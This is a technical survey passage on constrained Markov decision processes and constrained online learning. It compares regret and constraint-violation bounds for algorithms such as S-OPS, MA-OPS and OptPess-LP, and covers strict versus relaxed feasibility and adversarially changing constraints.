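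The table omits logarithmic factors, and all the bounds hold with high probability. CV-OPS concentrates its violations at the start, while OptCMDP may spread them over the whole run. The better choice depends on whether the system can spend its first episodes somewhere a violation does little damage, such as a test track. The test environment must behave like the real one, or the baseline that CV-OPS finds there may not be safe in the real one.

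### Who supplies the baseline, and how its cost is known

Stradi and colleagues argue that real applications commonly offer a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. This is plausible for a web service that can decline to show an advertisement or a robot arm that can stay still, but less so for an aircraft in flight or a patient under anaesthetic, where doing nothing is itself dangerous. In such cases the baseline has to be an existing controller or a human procedure, and someone has to establish how much constraint cost it incurs.

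*Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (2022) does not assume a known safe action. Its algorithm is optimistic about both reward and risk, like OptCMDP, and it sometimes violates the constraint. The bounds on lost reward and net safety violation grow only as log² T for a given problem, up to any chosen finite precision.

Knowing a policy is easier than knowing its expected cost. Stradi and colleagues' analysis of S-OPS assumes the learner knows this cost exactly, which is unrealistic unless the cost is 0 by construction. Zuo and Stradi require only an upper bound b on the cost, and Liu and colleagues report that OptPess-LP doesn't need the exact value either.

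An engineer can obtain such a bound from past runs of the baseline. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost is at most the average over N independent runs plus H√(ln(1/δ)/(2N)). If all the runs in slow/fast cost 0, it takes 96 of them to show with 95% confidence that the expected cost is at most 0.125. With 20 steps per episode instead of one, the same precision takes about 38,000 runs, because each run's cost could then be anything from 0 to 20. The runs also have to come from the environment where the learner will operate. If a simulator underestimates the baseline's cost, more simulated data will not correct the resulting b.

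### If the margin is overstated

If b is higher than the baseline's true cost, the learner is more cautious than necessary and only reward suffers, as in the example with d = 0.05. If b is too low, the safety guarantee itself fails. Suppose the true cost is b + e. S-OPS still plays the baseline with probability μ, so the expected cost of the mixture can reach

μ(b + e) + (1 − μ)w = α + μe.

Suppose slow has a declared cost of 0 but a true cost of 0.2 in the slow/fast example. With w = 1, S-OPS plays slow with probability 0.75, so the expected cost is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.4 instead of 0.25. The learner exceeds the limit by 60%, even though the baseline meets it and every confidence interval may be correct. The largest violations tend to come early, when μ is high.

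The damage is limited because μ shrinks as the learner gathers data. The bound on the sum of (1 − μ)(w − α) holds whether or not b is accurate. Combined with the inequality for μ, it limits the sum of μ over the run to order √T/d, where d is the declared margin. The total violation caused by the error is at most e times that sum. An overstated margin therefore turns zero violation into violation of order √T, the same rate that OptCMDP achieves with no baseline.

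The same mistake has a different effect on OptPess-LP, which uses b to decide when to stop playing only the baseline but certifies other policies from its own data. With a declared cost of 0, it plays only slow until the pessimistic cost of slow falls below 0.125. If the true cost is 0.2 and the confidence intervals hold, that never happens, so the learner plays slow forever. It remains safe, but its regret is linear. If the true cost is 0.3, the learner also plays slow forever, but it exceeds the limit by 0.05 in every episode, so its violation is linear too.

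In both cases, the learner keeps observing the baseline's cost, so its data would eventually reveal the error. As published, S-OPS and OptPess-LP do not check these observations against b. Such a check would be simple to add, but it would detect the error only after enough episodes to distinguish the true cost from the declared one, and the learner might already have exceeded the limit in some of them.

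## How much regret a stricter safety guarantee must cost

OptCMDP and SV-OPS keep positive violation to order √T, with regret bounds that do not depend on the Slater margin ρ. Algorithms that violate the constraint less, or never, have regret bounds that grow as ρ or the baseline margin d shrinks. Stradi and colleagues prove that any algorithm that keeps violation below order √T has regret of at least order √T/ρ in some environment. With T = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1, √T is 100 and √T/ρ is 1,000.

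### Two environments that look alike

The proof uses two environments, each with one state, one step per episode and a cost limit of 0.5. There are two actions. "Bold" always earns 0.5 and "careful" always earns 0. Costs are randomly 0 or 1, with these averages:

| Action | Reward | Average cost, over-limit environment | Average cost, at-limit environment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bold | 0.5 | 0.5 + x | 0.5 |
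| Careful | 0 | 0.5 − ρ | 0.5 − ρ |

Zuo and Stradi, who extend this construction, set x = 1/(8√T), which is 0.00125 for T = 10,000.

Let qₜ be the probability that the learner plays careful in episode t. In the over-limit environment, its expected cost exceeds the limit by x − (x + ρ)qₜ. A learner that never breaks the limit must therefore play careful with probability at least x/(x + ρ), which is about 1.2% when ρ = 0.1, or 123 times in 10,000 episodes. If the learner may accumulate a total violation of V, adding up over the run gives

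Σₜ qₜ ≥ (xT − V) / (x + ρ).

Playing careful causes no regret in the over-limit environment, because the optimal constrained policy has to play careful there too. In the at-limit environment, bold is safe, so each careful episode adds 0.5 to the regret.

The learner could avoid the waste if it knew which environment it was in. But the two differ only in the cost of bold, and telling an average of 0.50125 from one of 0.5 takes on the order of 1/x² = 640,000 observations. Formally, the relative entropy between the two possible histories is at most 4Tx² = 1/16. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event then differs by less than 1/4 between the environments. If the learner is safe in the over-limit environment with probability 1 − δ, it is therefore equally cautious in the at-limit environment with probability at least 3/4 − δ. Its regret there is at least

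(xT − V) / (2(x + ρ)) ≥ (√T/8 − V) / (4ρ),

provided that x is at most ρ and V at most √T/8. With V = 0, the right-hand side is √T/(32ρ).

In the example, the left-hand side is about 62 and the simplified bound is about 31. Both are far below 1,000 because the notation "order √T/ρ" omits the constant 1/32. The theorem shows how regret must grow as T increases and ρ shrinks, but guarantees only a modest loss at these values.

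A learner that always plays bold has no regret in the at-limit environment, and its violation in the over-limit environment is xT = 12.5. Avoiding those 12.5 units of violation means giving up 62 units of reward, or 4.94 per unit of violation. This ratio equals the optimal Lagrange multiplier in the over-limit environment, 0.5/(x + ρ). Both are large when the margin is narrow because the learner must give up a lot of reward to reduce its expected cost by a small amount.

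Allowing violation of a small constant times √T isn't enough to avoid the bound, because the same formula gives regret of at least √T/(64ρ) when V = √T/16. The calculation uses only the sum of the excesses, so it also applies to signed violation. OptPess-PrimalDual keeps signed violation below a constant, so it cannot avoid the factor 1/ρ in its regret bound either.

It is realistic for an optimal action to lie exactly on the limit, because the optimal policy in a CMDP uses up the whole limit whenever the constraint reduces the achievable reward. If it had slack left, mixing in a little of a better but unsafe policy would earn more. However, the theorem relies on an artificial choice of x, which shrinks as T grows. Like the general √T lower bound, it therefore doesn't imply that regret in a fixed environment keeps growing at this rate.

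### What a weak baseline adds

Zero violation has a further cost if the learner's baseline has less slack than the best available policy. Zuo and Stradi prove that any algorithm that is safe in every episode with high probability has, in some environment, regret of at least order

√T/ρ + 1/(dρ).

The theorem requires ρ ≤ 1/8 and T ≥ 1/(dρ). The first term comes from adding a baseline action with margin d to the bold/careful pair. The second comes from a different pair of environments, in which the learner knows that one of two rewarding actions is safe but not which one.

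| Action | Reward | Average cost, left-safe environment | Average cost, right-safe environment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 0 | 0.5 − d | 0.5 − d |
| Left | 1 | 0.5 − ρ | 0.5 + 2ρ |
| Right | 1 | 0.5 + 2ρ | 0.5 − ρ |

Let p be the total probability of left and right. A policy that is safe in both environments must also meet the limit when its two expected costs are averaged. On average, left and right each cost 0.5 + ρ/2, so

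(1 − p)(0.5 − d) + p(0.5 + ρ/2) ≤ 0.5, which gives p ≤ 2d/(ρ + 2d).

With ρ = 0.1 and d = 0.01, the learner can play the rewarding actions in at most one in six episodes. It plays the baseline in the others and loses 1 each time.

Only the rewarding actions reveal which environment the learner is in. Their average costs differ by 3ρ between the environments, so the learner needs on the order of 1/ρ² observations of them. It obtains these at a rate of at most about 2d/ρ per episode, so it needs on the order of

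(1/ρ²) × (ρ/d) = 1/(dρ)

episodes. In the example this is 1,000.

The formal argument follows the learner until it first plays a policy that is unsafe in at least one of the environments. Until then, each episode adds at most 96dρ to the relative entropy between the two histories. The total over the first 1/(768dρ) episodes is therefore at most 1/8, so the learner must behave similarly in both environments. If it were likely to switch to such a policy in these episodes, it would break the limit in one of the environments more often than δ allows. The comparison has to end at the first switch because a learner that often plays left or right can quickly find out which is safe.

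The resulting regret is at least 1/(1152dρ) with probability at least 3/4 − 2δ. The constant is again small, so for ρ = 0.1 and d = 0.01 this bound is less than one unit of reward, and it reaches about 87 only when d falls to 0.0001.

### When the bound becomes linear

If both margins are as small as 1/√T, then √T/ρ and 1/(dρ) both equal T, and regret is linear. The bold/careful pair makes this concrete. With ρ = 1/√T and x = 1/(8√T), a safe learner has to play careful with probability at least

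(1/8) / (1/8 + 1) = 1/9

in every episode, however large T is. In the at-limit environment it loses at least T/18. For T = 10,000, where both margins are 0.01, this is about 556.

The impossibility result for a baseline with no slack therefore weakens gradually as the slack grows. For a run of T episodes, slack of order 1/√T can be as bad, up to constants, as no slack. A longer run helps only if the slack stays fixed. With ρ = 0.01, √T/ρ is a tenth of T after a million episodes.

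A weak baseline can have the same effect even when the environment allows a large safety margin. With ρ = 0.1, d = 0.001 and T = 10,000, the term √T/ρ is 1,000, but 1/(dρ) is 10,000, which equals T. Up to constants, the learner may spend the entire run establishing that a better baseline is safe.

### MA-OPS searches for a better baseline

The regret bound of S-OPS is of order √T/d, whereas the lower bound contains d only in a term that does not grow with T. With T = 10,000, ρ = 0.1 and d = 0.01, √T/d is 10,000, while the lower bound's expression, √T/ρ + 1/(dρ), is 2,000. Zuo and Stradi close this gap with Margin-Adaptive Optimistic Policy Search (MA-OPS), which first searches for a baseline with more slack and then runs S-OPS with it.

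During the search, MA-OPS does not use reward. It uses its confidence intervals to find the policy with the largest margin under the most favourable costs and transitions the data allow. With high probability, this optimistic margin is at least ρ. MA-OPS then evaluates the same policy under the least favourable costs and transitions, which gives a lower bound on the policy's true margin that holds with high probability. The search stops when either this pessimistic margin or the original d is at least half the optimistic margin. The selected baseline therefore has a known margin of at least ρ/2, even though the algorithm never determines ρ exactly.

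Until then, MA-OPS mixes the candidate policy with the original baseline using the S-OPS rule, so every episode meets the limit. It updates its estimates only after episodes in which it played the candidate.

In the previous section's example, slow has a cost of 0, but the learner is given only an upper bound of 0.2. Here d is 0.05 and ρ is 0.25. MA-OPS can raise the known margin from 0.05 to at least 0.125 by estimating the cost of slow or another low-cost policy. S-OPS uses the declared margin of 0.05 for the whole run.

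The length of the search matches the lower bound's second term. After n candidate episodes, the gap between the optimistic and pessimistic margins is on average at most about c/√n, where c depends on S, A and H. The search continues only while the gap exceeds ρ/2, so n is at most of order c²/ρ². Before each candidate episode, the expected number of times MA-OPS plays the baseline is at most the current gap divided by d. The gaps add up to at most about c√n, or c²/ρ, so there are at most about c²/(dρ) baseline episodes in expectation. If we assumed the worst waiting time, of order H/d, before every candidate episode, the bound would be of order 1/(dρ²) instead.

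In this report's notation, c² is H⁴S²A, so the search takes Õ(H⁴S²A/(dρ)) episodes. The full regret bound is

Õ(H³S√(AT)/ρ + H⁵S³A/(dρ)).

The upper bound matches the lower bound in T, d and ρ, up to logarithmic factors. The dependence on S, A and H remains unsettled, because the environments used to prove the lower bound have only one state, three actions and one step. The factor H⁵S³A can also make the upper bound's second term very large in problems with many states, actions or steps.

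| Permitted positive violation | Assumption | Regret lower bound | Regret of a known algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order √T | A feasible policy exists | √T | √T (SV-OPS) |
| Constant | A strictly safe policy exists | √T/ρ | √T/min{ρ, ρ²} + 1/ρ⁴ (CV-OPS) |
| Zero | Baseline with known margin d | √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) | √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) (MA-OPS) |

The table leaves out logarithms and all other factors. CV-OPS ends by running S-OPS, so the newer analysis of S-OPS should reduce the leading term for CV-OPS to √T/ρ as well. The lower bound in the first row already holds without constraints.

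### The lower bounds do not need an adversary

The regret bounds for SV-OPS, S-OPS, CV-OPS and MA-OPS hold even when an adversary chooses new losses in every episode. The √T/ρ and 1/(dρ) lower bounds do not depend on such an adversary. In both pairs of environments used to prove them, the rewards are fixed, noise-free and identical across the pair, so a learner that knew all the rewards in advance would do no better. Assuming fixed reward distributions therefore does not remove the extra regret that safety requires.

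Earlier work on bandits had left this open. Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, study a one-state, one-step problem with random rewards and a known safe action of margin d. Their algorithm, Optimistic Pessimistic Bandit (OPB), chooses a mixture of actions by overestimating rewards and costs, in the same spirit as OptPess-LP. Every mixture it plays meets the expected-cost limit with high probability, and its regret is Õ(√(AT)/d). They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order

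max(√(AT), 1/d²).

The two bounds do not match. In the lower bound, the margin affects only a term that stays constant as T grows, so the bound allows an algorithm whose regret is eventually of order √(AT), however narrow the margin. With d = ρ = 0.1, T = 10,000 and the factor A left out, √T and 1/d² are both 100, while √T/ρ is 1,000. The bold/careful pair is itself a bandit problem with fixed rewards, so the result of Stradi and colleagues rules out such an algorithm. For d = ρ, their result matches OPB's regret in T and the margin. The environments have only two actions, so they don't show that the factors √A and 1/ρ must be multiplied together.

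The term 1/d² is the special case of 1/(dρ) in which the baseline has the largest possible margin. Zuo and Stradi note that the construction behind 1/d² has d = ρ. Their own construction lets the two margins differ, which shows how much regret comes from starting with a poor baseline when a better one exists.

In simulations, Pacchiano and colleagues tested OPB on a problem with four actions, including a safe one with cost 0. As they lowered the cost limit, the safe action's margin shrank and regret increased, while OPB continued to satisfy the constraint. The lowest limit, 0.2, equaled the cost of the action with the highest reward. As in the at-limit environment, the optimal policy could play that action all the time, but OPB first had to learn that it was safe. The curves, averaged over ten runs, match the predicted direction but do not test the exact dependence on 1/d.

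The baseline's reward matters too. For rewards between 0 and 1, Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, replace the factor 1/d in the margin-dependent part of the regret with

(1 − r₀) / d,

where r₀ is the safe action's average reward. If d = 0.1, a baseline that earns 0 gives a factor of 10, while one that earns 0.95 gives 0.5. The bold/careful example shows why. If careful earned 0.45 instead of 0, the 123 careful episodes would waste about 6 units of reward instead of 62. A company that already runs a safe and nearly optimal policy may therefore lose little by insisting on safety while it looks for improvements, even if its margin is narrow.

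Some easier problems also avoid the worst case. Zuo and Stradi report that Amani and colleagues (2019) obtained lower regret for constraints on individual actions when the optimal action has a known positive safety margin. The learner then does not have to determine whether the best action is just inside or just outside the limit.

### Returning a policy that meets the limit exactly

The same trade-off appears when the goal is to find one good policy, and only the policy returned at the end is judged. Theorists then count how much data the learner needs for a chosen accuracy ε. Under relaxed feasibility, the returned policy's expected reward must be within ε of the optimum and its expected cost may exceed the limit by at most ε:

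R(π) ≥ R(π*) − ε and C(π) ≤ α + ε.

Strict feasibility has the same reward requirement but allows no excess cost, so C(π) ≤ α.

In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) showed that strict feasibility multiplies the number of samples needed in a discounted CMDP by 1/((1 − γ)²ρ²), where γ is the discount factor. A lower bound shows that this factor is unavoidable in the worst case. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the total value of a reward of 1 in every step and plays the role of H. Both results assume a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner asks about, so the learner does not have to work out how to reach distant states.

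Liu, Li and Yang obtained the corresponding result for a learner that must collect its data in episodes. Their algorithm needs (H/ρ)² times as many episodes under strict feasibility as under relaxed feasibility. With H = 20 steps per episode and ρ = 1, that is 400 times as many. They compare their bound for strict feasibility with the lower bound for discounted CMDPs and conclude that online learning is no harder than learning with a simulator.

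A third version concerns systems that run indefinitely, such as sensor networks with a limit on average power. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2026) uses the long-run average reward and cost per step, again with a simulator. Its bounds depend on two quantities instead of a horizon. B is an upper bound on the expected time before the system leaves its transient states for good, and J measures how much a poor starting state can reduce total reward relative to the long-run average.

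| Setting | Data needed, relaxed | Data needed, strict | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, simulator (Vaswani and colleagues) | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ρ²) | 1/((1 − γ)²ρ²) |
| Episodes, online (Liu, Li and Yang) | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²) | H²/ρ² |
| Long-run average, simulator (Wei, Li and Yang) | SA(B + J)/ε² | SA(B + J)/(ε²ρ²) | 1/ρ² |

The bounds omit logarithms. The middle row counts episodes and the other rows count simulator samples, so only the increases can be compared between rows. Each increase is the largest possible total reward divided by ρ, squared. For long-run averages the largest reward is 1, so the last increase does not include H or 1/(1 − γ).

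The squared factor comes from planning with a tightened limit. To ensure the true cost stays below α, the learner aims for α − Δ and estimates costs to within about Δ. As with OptPess-PrimalDual, tightening the limit by Δ can reduce reward by up to HΔ/ρ. To lose at most ε of reward, the learner must choose Δ of order ερ/H. The number of samples grows as 1/Δ², so it increases by a factor of (H/ρ)². In the average-reward case, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* sets Δ to ερ/32.

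For relaxed feasibility, the learner loosens the limit instead. The loosened problem has slack of order ε even if ρ is much smaller, so the multiplier stays bounded and the result does not depend on ρ. The returned policy may exceed the original limit by at most the permitted ε.

The bold/careful environments also show why strict feasibility requires more samples. Suppose ρ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01. If bold might exceed the limit by x = 0.002, a strictly feasible policy has to play careful about 2% of the time. If bold is actually exactly at the limit, this loses about 0.01 of reward, which is the whole permitted error. The learner therefore needs to detect differences of about 0.002 in cost, which takes on the order of 250,000 samples. Under relaxed feasibility, it can play bold all the time, because an excess of 0.002 is within the tolerance. It only needs to detect excesses of about 0.01 or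 more, which takes on the order of 10,000 samples.

These results agree with the regret bounds. Regret of order √T/ρ means an average loss of 1/(ρ√T) per episode, which falls to ε after about 1/(ρ²ε²) episodes. Without the factor 1/ρ, this would take about 1/ε² episodes.

Strict feasibility does not make the learning process safe. A learner with a simulator can try dangerous actions without doing harm. But the algorithm of Liu, Li and Yang learns in the actual environment, and their analysis bounds only signed violation during learning.

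## Constraints that change adversarially

All the guarantees discussed so far assume that costs come from a fixed distribution, even when an adversary chooses the losses. If an adversary can choose the costs too, no learner can guarantee both sublinear violation and sublinear regret against the best fixed policy that satisfies the constraint on average over the run. Researchers have therefore either weakened the benchmark or limited how much the adversary can change the costs.

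Most of this work concerns problems with one state and one step, so each episode is a single round. In this section, costs are measured relative to the limit and range from −1 to 1. A policy satisfies the constraint if its expected cost is at most 0.

### The impossibility result

*Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009) proves the result with a small game. Each round, the learner chooses "risky" or "cautious", while the adversary chooses "mild" or "harsh".

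| Learner's action | Adversary plays mild | Adversary plays harsh |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | Reward 1, cost −1 | Reward 1, cost +1 |
| Cautious | Reward 0, cost −1 | Reward −1, cost −1 |

If the adversary plays harsh in a fraction q of the rounds, "always risky" has an average cost of 2q − 1. When q is at most one half, this policy satisfies the constraint on average and earns a reward of 1 per round, so it is the benchmark. When q is 1, a feasible policy can play risky at most half the time, and the best average reward is 0.

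The adversary plays harsh until the learner's overall share of risky choices is at most three quarters. It then plays mild for as many rounds as the harsh phase lasted, and starts again.

If a harsh phase never ended, the learner would keep playing risky more than 3/4 of the time, and its average cost would end up at 1/2 or more. A learner that satisfies the constraint must therefore play cautious often enough to end the phase. After the mild phase that follows, q is exactly 1/2, so the benchmark earns 1 in every round. The learner's share of risky choices was at most 3/4 when the mild phase began. That phase at most doubles the length of the run, so the share is at most 7/8 when it ends. By then, the learner has averaged at least 1/8 less reward per round than the benchmark, and the same is true at the end of every cycle.

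A wide safety margin doesn't help here, since the impossibility holds even though the cautious option has a slack of 1 in every round. *Online Learning with Constraints*, a conference paper by Mannor and Tsitsiklis, had already reported this impossibility.

A simpler example shows that the difficulty doesn't require an adversary that reacts to the learner. The example has two actions, A and B, and two possible second halves.

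| Action | First T/2 rounds | Second half, "relief" | Second half, "no relief" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reward 1, cost +1 | Reward 0, cost −1 | Reward 0, cost +1 |
| B | Reward 0, cost 0 | Reward 0, cost 0 | Reward 0, cost 0 |

Let x be the expected number of times the learner plays A in the first half, which is the same in both cases because the first halves are identical. With relief, "always A" has a total cost of 0 and earns T/2, so the learner's regret is T/2 − x. Without relief, no action in the second half has a negative cost, so the learner's signed violation is at least x. The regret with relief plus the violation without it is therefore at least T/2. With T = 10,000, at least one of them is 2,500 or more.

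The learner cannot know in the first half whether it will be able to make up for its early violations. Seeing each round's reward and cost before acting would not help, because they are the same in both cases during that half. *Lazy Lagrangians with Predictions for Online Learning* (2022) proves that the impossibility holds in general, even for a learner that sees this information in advance.

If only positive violation counts, the relief case alone is enough, because "Always A" has a positive violation of 5,000 and any learner that earns nearly as much reward must violate the constraint nearly as often.

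Mannor and colleagues also determine what a learner can achieve. They split the rounds into groups and require a separate policy for each group to satisfy the constraint within that group. The learner can guarantee the average reward of these policies under the least favourable split. In their game, this is 1 − q per round. When q is one half, the guarantee is 0.5, compared with the benchmark's 1, because the adversary may have put all the harsh rounds together. With a single constraint, no learner can guarantee more.

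### A benchmark that is feasible in every round

The most common response is to compare the learner only with fixed actions that satisfy the constraint in every round. In the A/B example, this excludes A in both cases, so the benchmark becomes "always B", which earns nothing. A learner that always plays B therefore has no regret. In the case with relief, this benchmark earns 5,000 less than the benchmark that is feasible on average.

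Most results with this benchmark are in constrained online convex optimisation. In each round the learner picks a point xₜ in a convex set, then sees a convex loss function fₜ and a constraint gₜ(x) ≤ 0, where gₜ is convex. In 2024, Sinha and Vaze obtained regret of order √T and positive violation of order √T log T, without assuming a strictly feasible point. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sarkar and Sinha, 2025) describes Sinha and Vaze's method and extends it so that the bounds hold at every time t, not just at a final time known in advance.

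The method adds up the learner's positive violation so far, Qₜ, and runs ordinary gradient descent on the penalised loss

fₜ(x) + λe^(λQₜ) × [gₜ(x)]⁺, with λ = 1/(2√T).

A Lagrange multiplier falls when the learner has slack, but this penalty weight never falls, because Qₜ includes only positive violations.

The proof tracks the quantity e^(λQₜ) − 1. In each round it grows by at most the penalty that the learner pays. The benchmark never pays a penalty, because it is feasible in every round. The learner's regret on the penalised losses is therefore at least its true regret plus e^(λQ_T) − 1. With suitably scaled functions, gradient descent keeps the penalised regret below √T + ½e^(λQ_T). Combining the two gives

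regret + ½e^(λQ_T) ≤ √T + 1.

Regret is thus at most √T + 1. It is also at least about −T, so e^(λQ_T) is at most of order T, and Q_T is at most of order √T log T. A benchmark that was feasible only on average would incur penalties in some rounds, so the argument would fail.

The every-round benchmark can be too strict even without an adversary. Suppose that in the slow/fast example, the cost of fast is randomly 0 or 1, with an average of 0.2. The optimal constrained policy always plays fast and earns 1. A policy that must also meet the limit of 0.25 in rounds where fast costs 1 can play fast with probability at most 0.25, so it earns at most 0.4. Yu, Lee and Lee (2026) point out in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* that results for the every-round benchmark therefore do not carry over to random constraints. For random constraints, their method achieves regret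 of order √T and signed violation of order √T log T against a benchmark that is feasible in expectation. A slightly modified version achieves the same rates for adversarial constraints, with the every-round benchmark and positive violation.

*Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) proposes an intermediate K-benchmark, which has to stay within budget over windows of K rounds. Setting K = 1 gives the every-round benchmark, and K = T gives the one that is feasible on average. In the relief case, "always A" fails for every K below T, because a window that starts in round 1 contains more rounds with cost +1 than with cost −1.

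Limiting the adversary over short windows can help in a similar way. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Gradient Equilibrium*, study a forecaster that may never predict a probability above one half and wants its average prediction to match the average outcome. Suppose the outcomes over T rounds are either all 0, or 0 in the first half and 1 in the second. Let P be the sum of the predictions in the first half. The average error is at least P/T in the all-zero case and at least 1/4 − P/T in the other, so in one of the cases it is at least 1/8. But if the outcomes in every window of K rounds average at most one half, the forecaster can predict the average of the previous K outcomes, and its error is of order K/T.

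### Whether √T regret forces √T violation

Researchers widely believed that, with the every-round benchmark, any algorithm with regret of order √T must have positive violation of order √T in the worst case, at least in two or more dimensions. *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) disproves this for two dimensions by showing that an existing algorithm with √T regret has violation of order T^(1/3).

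The algorithm takes a gradient step using the latest loss, then moves to the nearest point that satisfies all the constraints seen so far. The set of such points can only shrink. In each round, the violation is at most a constant times p, the distance from the learner's point to the new set.

The proof shows that each such move removes a certain amount of area or perimeter from the set. Draw a line through the point where the learner lands, at right angles to the move, and let w be the length of this line inside the old set. The new set lies entirely on the far side of the line, so its area is smaller by at least pw/2. Its perimeter is smaller by at least

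√(p² + w²/4) − w/2.

If w is less than p, the perimeter falls by at least about 0.6p. The original perimeter is finite, so the violations in such rounds add up to at most a constant. If w is at least p, the perimeter may fall very little, but the decrease in area times the decrease in perimeter is at least about 0.3p³. Since the original area and perimeter are both finite, Hölder's inequality then limits the sum of p over T rounds to order T^(1/3).

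Balasundaram and colleagues conjectured that the algorithm's violation in two dimensions is in fact constant. In July 2026 they ruled this out themselves. Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026), in *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm*, construct a problem in n dimensions where the same algorithm has violation of at least order

T^((n−1)/(2n)).

An adversarial construction in n dimensions produces total constraint violation of order T^((n−1)/(2n)) over T rounds. This is T^(1/4) in two dimensions and T^(1/3) in three, and the exponent approaches one half as n grows. The construction uses T^(1/n) nested spheres with about T^((n−1)/(2n)) points on each. The losses lead the learner from point to point, and each time it arrives, a new constraint excludes that point but none of the later ones. Each exclusion causes a violation of order T^(−1/n),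 which cancels the number of spheres, so the total violation grows at the same rate as the number of points on one sphere.

In two dimensions, the true rate for this algorithm lies between T^(1/4) and T^(1/3), but the lower bound does not apply to other algorithms. For algorithms with regret of order √T, the best general lower bound on violation that Balasundaram and colleagues report is of order √n, which does not grow with T. It therefore remains open whether some algorithm can combine √T regret with violation below √T in three or more dimensions.

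An algorithm can achieve less violation if it is allowed more regret. In *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, Sinha and Vaze obtain regret of order √T + T^β and violation of order T^(1−β), up to logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the size of the problem. For example, β = 3/4 gives regret of order T^(3/4) and violation of order T^(1/4).

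Other recent work removes the logarithm from the √T log T bound. Balasundaram and colleagues report that Sarkar and Sinha proved violation of order √T for the gradient-and-projection algorithm in any dimension n. The constant in that proof can grow extremely fast with n. *Nested Convex-Body Chasing for Online Optimization with Evolving Feasible Sets* (Sarkar and Chakrabartty, 2026) reduces it to about √(n log n) with a different algorithm. After each round, the learner finds a point that satisfies all the constraints so far and plays it in the next round. The violation is then at most a constant times the distance between successive points, which the algorithm keeps small. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at some minimum rate, both regret and violation are of order log T.

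These results are consistent with the bold/careful lower bound, under which violation far below √T increases regret by a factor of 1/ρ. That bound is for a learner that observes only random costs and must estimate their averages, whereas here the learner observes the whole constraint function exactly after each round.

### When the learner sees only part of the cost

Noisy observations can make it impossible to keep both regret and violation sublinear, even against the every-round benchmark. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (Aggarwal, 2026) compares two problems in which the learner picks a number x between 0 and 1 in each round and earns x. In the first, the limit is always x ≤ 1/2, but the observed constraint value has a random error of +θ or −θ. In the second, the observations are exact, but the limit moves up or down by θ at random in each round. The learner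 sees the same data in both problems. If it stays below 1/2 − θ to be safe in the second, it loses reward in the first. If it instead plays close to 1/2, it earns nearly the full reward in the first but violates the constraint about half the time in the second. As a result, either expected regret in the first problem or expected positive violation in the second is at least θT/3.

Knowing the noise distribution helps very little. Even when the noise is Gaussian with a known, fixed variance, the larger of regret and positive violation is at least of order T(log log T / log T)² in the worst case, which is almost linear in T.

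A learner can still limit how far it overspends a budget. Aggarwal's algorithm, LEDGER, has expected regret of order √T and limits the largest total overspend over any run of consecutive rounds to order √(T log T). This total is the capacity that a reserve, such as a battery, would need to cover all the overspending if it started full and could store savings only up to that capacity.

The same problem arises in CMDPs with bandit feedback. Roy and Das (2026), in *Optimal Regret and Hard Violation for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, adapt the approach of Sinha and Vaze to CMDPs with adversarial losses and constraints. They report Õ(√T) bounds on both regret and "hard" violation, even with unknown transitions and bandit feedback. Their algorithms need neither Slater's condition nor a known safe policy, and perform only one projection per episode.

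The bandit result cannot hold for every definition of a feasible benchmark. Suppose the actions "up" and "down" each have reward 1, and "wait" has reward and cost 0. In one environment, a coin toss in each episode assigns a cost of +1 to "up" and −1 to "down", or the reverse. A policy that plays each of these two actions half the time has an expected cost of 0 in every episode and earns 1. In another environment, the coin toss assigns the same cost, +1 or −1, to both "up" and "down", so only "always wait" is feasible in every episode.

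A learner that sees only the cost of its chosen action cannot tell these environments apart. Let W be the expected number of times it plays up or down. Its expected regret is T − W in the first environment, and its expected positive violation is W/2 in the second, so at least one of these is T/3 or more. The bound of Roy and Das for bandit feedback therefore requires a stricter benchmark or a different measure of violation. For instance, this example no longer applies if each action's excess counts separately, so that down cannot offset up within a policy.

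### Settling for a fraction of the optimal reward

Another option is to keep the benchmark that is feasible on average but aim for only part of its reward. This requires a policy that satisfies the constraint with slack in every round, so ρ here means the largest slack that any single policy can maintain throughout the run. Suppose the learner follows the benchmark with probability ρ/(1 + ρ) and the strictly safe policy otherwise. The benchmark exceeds the limit by at most 1 in any round, so the expected cost of the mixture is at most

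(ρ/(1 + ρ)) × 1 − (1/(1 + ρ)) × ρ = 0.

The mixture is therefore feasible in every round and, if rewards are non-negative, earns at least a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the benchmark's reward. Any algorithm with √T regret against the every-round benchmark then earns at least this fraction of the benchmark's reward, minus a term of order √T.

If B in the A/B example had a cost of −0.25 instead of 0, ρ would be 0.25 and the fraction would be 20%. The learner could play A one time in five throughout the first half and earn 1,000, compared with the 5,000 that "always A" earns. With ρ = 0.1, the fraction falls to 9%. Regret against the full benchmark remains linear in both cases.

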